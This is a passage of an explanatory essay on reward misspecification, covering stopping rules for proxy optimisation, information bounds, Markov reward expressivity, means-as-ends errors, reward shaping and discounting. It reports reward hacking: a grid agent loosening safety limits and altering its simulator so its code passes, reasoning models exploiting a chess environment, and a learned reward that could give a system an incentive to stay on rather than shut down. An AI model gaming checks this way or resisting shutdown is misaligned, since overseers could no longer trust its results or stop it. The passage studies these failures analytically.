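Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop. The designer chooses an upper bound θ on the true angle and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its full slope. In the example, the full slope is 1 and the slope along the edge is 0.45. A designer who sets θ at 45° stops at the edge, because sin 45° is 0.71, while one who can justify 14° continues, because sin 14° is 0.24. Setting θ too high can mean stopping too early. If the true utility is x + y/4 and the designer sets θ at 45°, the student ends up with 4 when she could have had 5.

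Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That frequency depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail. With the rule, no drop occurred, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than θ, and estimating the angle requires some independent way to judge the true reward.

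### How much information does a safe objective need?

Early stopping limits how far an optimiser pushes a flawed proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask what a proxy would have to contain for an optimiser to maximise it fully and safely. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, which excludes rewarding an agent for copying human actions. They define an outcome as a whole history, such as everything a coding agent observes while it runs a company's software.

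One definition of catastrophe compares two agents. The first has a policy that reflects no knowledge of the world or of human wishes, so it is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands the world but maximises an arbitrary objective, and could rearrange everything to suit that objective. The safety threshold lies somewhere between the average true rewards of these two agents, and an average true reward below the threshold counts as catastrophic.

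One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who thought of this strategy could forbid it, but it is difficult to forbid every such strategy in advance.

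The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and independent of what is attainable, then a proxy that keeps the agent at or above the threshold must carry at least

(1 / attainability) × D(threshold ‖ baseline)

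bits of information about the true reward. Attainability here means that of the most attainable outcome. The baseline is the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. If the highest attainability of any outcome is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

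A simplified case from the paper shows where the multiplication comes from. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and 1% are safe. The designer sorts all the outcomes at random into a million lists. Only one list will turn out to be available, and the agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome on it. The designer doesn't know which list that will be when writing the proxy, so the proxy must tend to put a safe outcome at the top of every list. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits for each list. Since the outcomes are independent, information about one list doesn't help with any other, so a million lists take at least 2.33 million bits.

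### How large is the requirement in practice?

The total of 2.33 million bits is under 0.3 megabytes, less than many digital photographs. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so collecting that much information from comparisons would take at least 2.33 million of them, which is a lot of work but possible.

The claim that a safe objective is impractical therefore depends mainly on attainability. Making the baseline 10,000 times smaller raises the requirement less than fourfold, but making attainability 10,000 times smaller raises it 10,000-fold. If every outcome includes the results of 100 fair coin flips that the agent can't influence or predict, no outcome has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the bound exceeds 10³⁰ bits.

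Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for their coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the factor D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which isn't the same as how long it takes to describe one. For D to reach a terabyte, almost unimaginably few of the possible histories would have to be safe. That may be true if most possible histories are meaningless noise, but then a simple rule against noise might exclude most of the noisy histories.

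The independence assumption prevents such rules from helping. Under it, a designer who learns that one history containing a blackout is bad can infer nothing about any other history with a blackout. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and different groups are independent. The bound then depends on how attainable the groups are.

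They argue that grouping might not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments, the group is no more attainable than any one of them.

The coin-flip example suggests otherwise. Two histories that differ only in flips nobody cares about belong in the same group, but they can't both happen, because the flips come out only one way. The group as a whole may therefore be certain even though each history in it is almost unattainable. For a power company, "the grid stays up and the safety limits stay in place" covers a vast number of histories with different weather, and a capable agent could probably bring about one of them in most years. If even one group has an attainability of a half, the bound in the earlier example falls to under 5 bits.

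Those 5 bits are a minimum under the model's assumptions, and a real objective might need far more, so a low bound doesn't show that writing a safe objective is easy. But unless every large group of equally good outcomes is also hard to attain, the theorem gives little support to the claim that the requirement is impossible to meet.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capability can improve results as well as avoid catastrophe. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some amount of optimisation will together give a better average result than the uninformed policy, provided only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof doesn't show which proxy to write, how much optimisation to allow, or whether the improvement will be large enough to matter.

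### Is failure the default?

Maier and colleagues consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They start from the gaps between what developers intend, what they write down and what the trained model pursues. They argue that larger models and datasets won't close these gaps, because far more functions fit a finite sample than the few that would perform best in the real world.

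Optimisation can stay useful despite a gap between the proxy and the goal if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. Maier and colleagues think this is unlikely for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained. Since nobody can tell beforehand when further optimisation will start to do harm, they want to limit it, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent.

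The step from a gap to a heavy tail is weak, because errors can occur in many directions without huge errors being common in any of them. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the information bound, which assumes an agent that maximises its proxy exactly. A model that falls short of this because its training stopped early is less extreme than that agent, and Maier and colleagues recommend early stopping as one remedy. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the question of when systems with fixed parameters are safe.

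A sceptic can reply that a proxy only has to be close enough to the goal. The theorem about omitted features assumes that an optimiser can adjust each valuable thing separately, but many valuable things tend to occur together. Separating them takes capability, so at each level of capability there may be a margin of error within which a proxy is safe, and that margin shrinks as capability grows. Whether failure is the default then depends on whether proxies improve faster than the margin shrinks. Making reward models larger helps, but Aouad and colleagues found that adding more comparisons improves them very slowly. Sceptics would need to show that reward models stay accurate on the unusual replies that strong optimisers find, not just on ordinary ones.

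Capable models may also understand what people meant by an imperfect instruction, but training rewards whatever scores well, and a model can understand the intention without acting on it. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that the engine was too strong for them to win by legal play. A model that can make this inference probably knows what a fair win is. A sceptic who relies on models' understanding would have to show that they still act on the intended goal when a loophole scores higher.

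The strongest reply to the pessimists is probably that people can correct objectives. The information bound applies to an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead ask about outcomes it is unsure of and receive feedback as it acts. The designer would then only have to judge the situations that arise.

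Gao and colleagues consider splitting the optimiser's total distance into k rounds, with fresh feedback and a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the peak gold score becomes k times as high and occurs k times as far from the start. They expect this to fail beyond some number of rounds. New labels also can't fix errors that the labellers don't notice.

Such errors may be common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes failures that rarely look like a collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. In the grid example, the number of outages falls and the code passes its tests until the blackout. Correction would work there only if somebody checked the safety limits directly before the grid failed. Pessimists would need to show that harmful errors usually survive such checks, or do lasting damage before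 anyone can carry them out.

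## How can a score on present states miss a long-run goal?

Even an objective that people can correct must take a form that can serve the goal. Most objectives in reinforcement learning score one step at a time, and the optimiser adds up the scores. Some goals don't fit that form. More often the goal would fit, but the people who write or teach the score also reward intermediate steps, and an optimiser can then score higher by repeating those steps than by reaching the goal.

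### What can a reward on single steps express?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a number received at each step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis by separating the task somebody has in mind from the reward that should convey it. The paper considers Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state).

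"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proves that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. For example, a robot on a grid might have to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. No reward based only on its position and its move makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

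A smaller task shows why. Suppose the student brings two problems to her assistant. She wants it to explain one and leave the other to her, and she doesn't mind which. The state records only which problem they are working on. The rewards are:

| | Explain it | Leave it to her |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | a | b |
| Second problem | c | d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable ones earn a + c for explaining both problems and b + d for explaining neither. Each pair totals a + b + c + d, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for best, all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues show the same pattern in an environment with two states and two actions.

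Such tasks don't seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using simulated environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some were impossible to express, and sets of very different policies tended to be harder to express than sets of similar ones. People's goals aren't random, though, so these results may not carry over to them.

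Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known environment or reports that none exists. But a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This is a problem for a long-run goal because the environment may change before anyone reaches the goal.

The usual reply is to add the relevant history to the state. If the state also records whether the assistant explained the first problem, the designer can easily express the student's task by giving a score of 1 for doing the opposite on the second problem and 0 for everything else.

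Including a full record of past choices in the state multiplies the number of possible states. A record of 20 such choices has more than a million possible values. Many tasks need only a summary, such as a count of the problems explained so far, but someone has to know which summary is enough. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

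### When is such a reward enough?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions. They start from a person's preferences between histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. Four of their conditions are standard in decision theory:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
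- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences meeting these conditions amount to maximising the expected value of some utility function. When the preferences are about histories, the reward at each step can be defined as the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating each one may require a memory of everything that has happened.

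The fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for that memory. If the same step is placed before two histories, it must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1, and that factor can depend only on the added step. When all five conditions hold, and only then, a Markov reward r exists for which the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

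u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The utility is a plain sum of rewards if γ is always 1, and it discounts later rewards exponentially if γ is a constant below 1.

The student's two problems break the fifth condition. She prefers the assistant to explain the second problem if it left the first to her, but to leave the second to her if it explained the first. A factor that is never negative can shrink the difference between explaining and leaving, but can't reverse its sign.

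Aversion to risk can break the same condition. Suppose a coin flip pays 0 or 1, and the optimiser then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If its user values the average total minus three times the variance of the total, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the coin's result, which always gives a total of 1 and so a value of 1. Always choosing 1 raises the average total to 1.5, but the variance of 0.25 reduces the value to 0.75. The right choice depends on the earlier flip, so the state has to record it.

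Even a score on a larger state can't capture every goal. A student might want to learn as much as possible while keeping her expected study time under ten hours a week. Bowling and colleagues show that goals like this, which limit an expected total, can violate independence and continuity. More memory can't remove these violations, because the two conditions already apply to whole histories. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three further classes of task, including modal tasks, which concern what remains possible as well as what happens.

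Being long-run doesn't stop a goal from passing these tests. The student wants to be able to run her analysis in spring. If the state records what she understands, that goal can be expressed exactly by a reward of 1 if she understands the analysis in spring and 0 otherwise. The company's difficulty is that it can't observe her understanding and doesn't want to wait until spring.

### Does a utility over whole trajectories say anything?

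A designer can avoid the limits of Markov rewards by assigning a utility to each whole trajectory. The drawback is that any behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind. Grace (2021), describing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, whose utility function could return 1 for exactly those twitches. AI Impacts (2021) similarly notes that a utility function could rank any given history of behaviour above all others.

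Shah was answering an argument that a highly capable AI will pursue goals in the world, possibly against people's interests. The argument assumes that such a system will have coherent preferences, meaning roughly that they meet the four standard conditions. It concludes that the system will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals. But if twitching also maximises a utility function, a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the world.

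Critics mostly accept the logic of Shah's argument. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace also argues that coherence still pushes systems towards goals.

An assistant's behaviour could disprove the claim that it maximises utility if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. For example, an assistant might move a student from study plan A to plan B, then to plan C, then back to A, with each change taking ten minutes of her time. If utility depends only on her final plan and the time she has left, and more time is better, no utility function favours this sequence, because it returns her to plan A with thirty minutes less. If utility can also depend on the order of the changes, some utility function does favour it.

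If a score on single steps can depend on the action, every fixed policy is optimal for some score. One such score gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other action. The claim that a system maximises utility is informative when the utility depends on outcomes that people can describe separately from the system's behaviour, or when they state the function before they watch the system act.

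Shah's objection therefore refutes the claim that mathematics alone makes capable systems pursue goals, but it doesn't show that they won't. Developers who train a system on the outcomes of long tasks may well produce one that pursues particular outcomes, but that claim needs evidence from trained systems.

A utility over trajectories can represent everything the student cares about, but the designer still has to work out which trajectories are good. Nobody can rank them all by hand, so designers usually go back to scoring steps, and they are then tempted to score the steps that lead towards the goal.

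### When a means is scored as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a small example to show how badly a score on present states can miss a long-run goal. An agent moves between three states. It earns 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and a large reward, M, in the terminal state. In the common and intermediate states, it can choose at each step to stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the common state reaches the intermediate state with a small probability, ε, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. A move from the intermediate state always reaches the terminal state, and the next step always returns the agent to the common state.

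For the student, the terminal state might be the moment she masters a topic. The intermediate state is the unpleasant work on a mistake the assistant has just pointed out, and the common state is the ordinary time before she is ready for another topic.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one in the terminal state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible average. An agent that moves to the intermediate state and stays there gets the worst possible average, −1.

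Now suppose a designer raises the proxy reward for the intermediate state to encourage the agent to enter it, and leaves the other two rewards correct.

| Proxy reward at the intermediate state | Proxy per step if the agent keeps moving | Proxy per step if it stays at the intermediate state | True reward per step of the policy the proxy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
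| 0 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.1 | 0.186 |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1 | −1 |

The agent switches from the best policy to the worst when the proxy reward at the intermediate state rises above about 0.198. Below that, the error is harmless. A proxy reward of 0.2 there is still only a hundredth of the reward at the terminal state, so the mistake would be hard to spot from the scores. The agent stays at the intermediate state because the terminal state, despite its higher reward, is followed by about 100 steps with no reward.

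Marklund and colleagues describe this error as a mixture of reward and value. Because the agent's task never ends, they define the value of a state as the expected total of future rewards, each measured against the best long-run average. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. The intermediate state is unpleasant but valuable, since an agent that has reached it is one step from the 20 points. Apart from changes of scale and starting point, the proxy is

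(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of conflation. With the numbers above, staying at the intermediate state becomes optimal when β passes about 6%. If M is 120 and ε is 1 in 1,000, a β of 1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove the general version for this three-state example. However small the share of value in the proxy, a large enough M and a small enough ε will make the agent stay at the intermediate state.

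### How comparisons turn value into reward

Designers may deliberately add expected future value to a reward to help an agent learn faster. This value can also enter the reward unintentionally, because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true might serve her more vegetables when she would rather have a healthier ice cream.

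The usual fit to comparisons, described earlier, counts only the rewards within each stretch of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state in which the stretch ends. They then consider stretches of a single step, all from the same starting state.

In the three-week example, polishing the student's draft led to a state with a reward of 5 and a value of 9, and correcting her mistake led to one with a reward of 1 and a value of 14. Both options start from the same state, so its reward cancels out, and a rater who thinks ahead compares 14 with 9. Given that difference of 5, the rater picks the correction about 99.3% of the time.

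The fitting method has to explain those odds using reward alone, so it sets the corrected state's reward 5 points above the polished one's. The true reward is 4 points lower. More data won't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the odds more precise.

Under the theorem, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. This requires that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, and that people choose as the model describes.

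In the three-state example, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. An agent that stays at the intermediate state earns 18.6 a step, while one that keeps moving earns about 0.38, so maximising the learned reward produces the worst policy. When ε is 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01.

The same learned reward would guide a short-sighted optimiser correctly. From the intermediate state, an agent that considers only the next step moves on, because 19.8 is more than 18.6, but an agent that plans for the long run stays, because it counts the 100 empty steps that follow. A state's value already includes the rewards expected after it, so an optimiser that adds up values over many steps counts the same future rewards repeatedly.

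When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, they see more of the consequences and have less to anticipate. Marklund and colleagues expect a standard fit to such comparisons to recover a mixture of reward and value, and they think severe failure would still follow, but their proof covers only single steps. In practice the mixture might be mild, and whether it would then do harm depends on the environment.

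The result also depends on what people expect the agent to do next. In the model, people rate the intermediate state highly because they assume the agent will go on to the terminal state. If they had seen the agent stay in the intermediate state for weeks, they would probably rate that state much lower. Feedback given in hindsight might therefore remove some of the error.

### When does the confusion do harm?

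Marklund and colleagues pick out two properties of the three-state example:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

The agent gets stuck in the intermediate state only because it can stay there and can't stay in the terminal state. If it could stay in the terminal state, it would, because the same learned reward gives it 19.8 a step there and only 18.6 at the intermediate state. If it had to leave the intermediate state after one step, its best policy under the learned reward would be to keep moving.

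Many human goals seem to have both properties. A student masters a topic once, a patient recovers once, and an engineer finishes a project once, but the work that leads there can go on indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. A reward function learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts would probably reward each short success. Curing the patient would end the rewards, so the AI therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The student's assistant could similarly keep finding mistakes for her to work on and never let her finish a topic.

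They also apply the idea to shutdown. If people want a system to shut down and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutting down, the system may get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. The incentive to keep running would then come from the score itself, whereas the usual worry is that a system will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve something else.

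Those cases are hypothetical. The closest real one comes from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key needed to complete the level. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The conference version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that a video of the agent shows a high learned reward as it moves up the ladder. That fits the paper's explanation, although one video doesn't rule out other errors in the learned reward.

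In *Private Eye*, another of the games, an agent moved back and forth under a suspect's window without catching him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward was also high for nearly catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate error.

Hand-written rewards have caused similar loops. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016, the designers wanted the agent to finish laps quickly and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly.

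This makes the mechanism credible, but how common it is remains unclear. Marklund and colleagues say that their main theorem covers only the three-state example and that an exact mixture of reward and value is unlikely in real settings. They leave measuring how often learned rewards fail in this way to later work.

### How to reward progress without changing the goal

Removing every reward for progress would often make learning too slow, because an agent rewarded only at a distant goal has little to learn from along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how a designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on their paper, uses the example of a bicycle that must pass through four positions in a row and then reach a goal.

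An agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and gains 100 for the last move, into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. The agent now gains 2 points for moving forward and still loses 1 for moving back, so it gains 1 point by going forward and back. Without discounting, it can score more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

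This happened in a more complicated simulation in 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The method of Ng and colleagues is called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this bonus for a move from s to s′:

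F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the task. For the bicycle, γ is 1, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has a potential of 9. Each forward move between positions still earns a bonus of 3, but each backward move now loses 3. Going forward and back costs 2 in total, as it did before the designer added anything.

The bonuses along any path from s₀ to sₙ cancel in the same way:

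[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. A ride from the first position to the goal therefore collects 9 in bonuses, whatever detours it takes. The bonuses raise the total for the most direct ride from 97 to 106. Every other successful ride also gains 9, so the ranking of successful rides doesn't change.

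With a discount factor below 1, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As the path gets longer, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the starting potential, which the agent can't affect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to a reward that leaves the optimal policies the same.

A plain bonus doesn't cancel, because nothing is subtracted when the agent leaves the state. In the three-state example, a bonus of 2 for each step in the intermediate state raises the reward there from −1 to 1, and the agent stays. Giving that state a potential of 2 and the others 0 would add 2 when the agent enters, nothing while it stays and −2 when it leaves. Staying would still average −1, and moving on would still average about 0.19. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, likewise distinguishes a plain bonus, which rewards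 the level of Φ, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in it.

The best potential is the value of each state. Klassen notes that with this choice the remaining value is zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. A state's value is therefore ideal when the agent receives only the changes in it, even though it produced the worst policy when the agent received it at every step.

A related approach scores each action by its advantage, which is how much worse it is than the best action available in that state. Staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.19 and moving on has 0, so the agent has no reason to stay. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues proved in 2024 that the exact advantage preserves optimal policies. But when Knox and colleagues used a learned approximation, agents performed poorly in a set of test environments.

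Potential-based shaping leaves unchanged which behaviour is optimal under the reward to which the designer adds the bonus. If that reward already scores means as if they were ends, as a reward fitted to people's comparisons may, shaping preserves the error. A designer who adds a bonus by hand knows which part of the score it is, but nobody has labelled which part of a learned reward scores means and which scores ends.

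The cancellation also depends on the optimiser's horizon. A badly chosen potential doesn't mislead an optimiser that adds up the whole path, but one that stops counting at step n keeps whatever potential the state has then, so an error in the potential can change what it does. For example, the company might reward the assistant each time its estimate of the student's understanding rises and take the reward back when the estimate falls. If the company stops counting at the end of each conversation, the assistant can still gain by making her seem to understand more than she does, because a later fall in the estimate isn't counted.

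## What does discounting do to an objective?

Few optimisers count every reward equally up to some step and then stop. Most objectives in reinforcement learning shrink a reward's weight a little with each step of delay. An optimiser that faces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, trace this model to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. It is now the most popular criterion in reinforcement learning, according to Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

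Discounting can change which action the student's assistant chooses. Over three equally weighted weeks, pointing out her mistake beat polishing her draft by 14 to 9. With a weekly discount factor γ of 0.6, polishing wins by about 7.2 to 6.6. The two actions tie when γ is about 0.65.

If every reward is 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.97 it is about 33 steps. Rewards beyond those 33 steps still carry about 37% of the total weight, and it takes 152 steps to cover 99%.

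When γ is close to 1, small changes to it can greatly change the value of long-run rewards. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by over 10%. The horizon also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.97 gives a horizon of 33 years if the optimiser acts once a year, but 33 days if it acts daily.

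### Why do people discount?

One reason to discount is that some people prefer to have good things sooner, and γ can describe how strong that preference is. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey objected in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. His objection applies only to pure time preference. An investor who could earn 3% a year elsewhere has a reason to discount next year's money, however vividly they imagine next year.

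Another reason to discount is that the process may end. If it has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, for causes the agent can't affect, then the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of an engine failing and somebody shutting down a robot.

Discounting also keeps the sums finite. Without it, a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever both add up to infinity, so their totals don't show which is better. At γ = 0.97, the sums are about 33 and 67.

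The remaining reason for discounting is that it makes learning easier. In one standard method, an agent repeatedly revises its estimate of each state's value, and every round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.90 and at most 459 at γ = 0.99. Distant rewards also make the estimates noisier. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) notes that a γ close to 1 can make training slow and severely unstable.

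In Dewanto and Gallagher's grid-navigation task, a higher discount factor γ slowed learning, while values below about 0.83 led to worse policies. They also cite a result that when rewards are rare, a γ that is too low in principle may give better results in practice, because it reduces the errors in the agent's estimates by more than it distorts the goal.

### When should the owner cut the timber?

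Suppose a stand of timber is worth 1 today and grows by 5% a year until year 30. By then it is worth 1.05³⁰, or about 4.32, and it stops growing. The owner can cut it once, and the reward is what the timber is worth on that day. For any year t up to 30, a plan to cut in year t has a discounted value of

γᵗ × 1.05ᵗ = (1.05γ)ᵗ.

Each year of waiting multiplies this value by 1.05γ. If γ is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952, this factor is more than 1 and the best plan is to wait until year 30; if γ is lower, it is to cut at once. Waiting beyond year 30 always lowers the value, because the timber has stopped growing but the discount continues.

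| Year of cutting | Timber | Value at γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.96 | γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| 30 | 4.32 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| 40 | 4.32 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1.28 |

Changing γ from 0.96 to 0.95 switches the policy from waiting to cutting at once, although the stated reward is the same. At γ = 0.95, cutting at once scores only 0.07 higher than waiting 30 years, but an owner who wants as much timber as possible loses more than three quarters of it.

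The jump is so large because the timber grows at a constant rate. Waiting is better than cutting as long as the growth rate exceeds (1−γ)/γ, which works like an interest rate. This threshold is 4.2% at γ = 0.96 and 5.3% at γ = 0.95. If growth slowed gradually with age, as it does in real forests, the best year to cut would move more gradually as γ changes.

Some kind of jump in behaviour is normal, though. Dewanto and Gallagher report a 1966 result that, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, the possible values of γ divide into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. A designer can therefore change γ within an interval without any effect, but crossing into another interval changes the behaviour. The same policy can even be optimal in two separate intervals, so raising γ doesn't always bring the optimiser closer to the patient policy.

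### Whose reason does the optimiser act on?

The value of 1.73 at γ = 0.97 can mean several things. An impatient owner might be certain to get 4.32 in year 30 but value it at 1.73 today. A patient owner, who does not discount for delay, might face a 3% chance each year that fire destroys the stand. The timber then has a 40% chance of surviving for 30 years, so its expected value is 1.73. Or an engineer may have picked 0.97 because training was unstable at 0.99, in which case we can learn nothing about the owner from the number.

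All three give the optimiser the same objective, so it waits until year 30 in each case. Their reasons would lead to different choices if the owner could pay for a firebreak. The owner who fears fire would pay something for one, because it makes the timber more likely to survive. An optimiser with a fixed γ gains nothing from a firebreak, since the discount stays at 3% whatever it does. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. Lattimore and Hutter mention the alternative of leaving out the discount and including the fire in the model of the environment, so that the optimiser could account for the firebreak's benefit.

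Moghimi and colleagues say that researchers typically treat the discount factor γ as a fixed part of the problem or a setting to tune, with little thought for its effect on the learned policy. Researchers also tend to measure the final result without discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the usual measure is the average total reward over the last several runs. In such cases the discounted sum is a proxy, even if every reward is right.

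### What if waiting always pays?

Removing the discount can cause the opposite failure. Suppose the timber grows by 5% a year forever and γ is 1. Cutting in year 100 gives about 131, but waiting another year gives 5% more, as it does in every other year. An optimiser that always compares cutting now with cutting later will never cut, so it ends up with nothing. No plan is optimal, because cutting a year later is always better and never cutting is worst of all.

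With a mild discount, the optimiser still never cuts. At γ = 0.97, each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value by about 1.02. Below γ = 0.952, it cuts at once. If growth continues forever at a constant rate, a fixed γ makes the optimiser cut either immediately or never, except at the exact boundary, where every year is equally good.

If γ stands for a 3% yearly risk of fire, the expected amount of timber rises with every extra year the owner plans to wait. The optimiser therefore keeps waiting until the stand burns, which is certain to happen eventually. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar problem in a coin-flipping game, where an agent that never quits always loses in the end. In another example, an agent can either tap a whole reservoir or maintain it for another step. If the agent believes its horizon is infinite, it never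 taps the reservoir and keeps giving up utility to maintain it.

An undiscounted optimiser can have no best time to stop even when the reward is bounded. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the reward for stopping after t steps is (t+1)/(t+2), so it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and never reaches 1. With any discount factor γ below 1, there is a best time to stop, and at γ = 0.97 it is after 4 steps.

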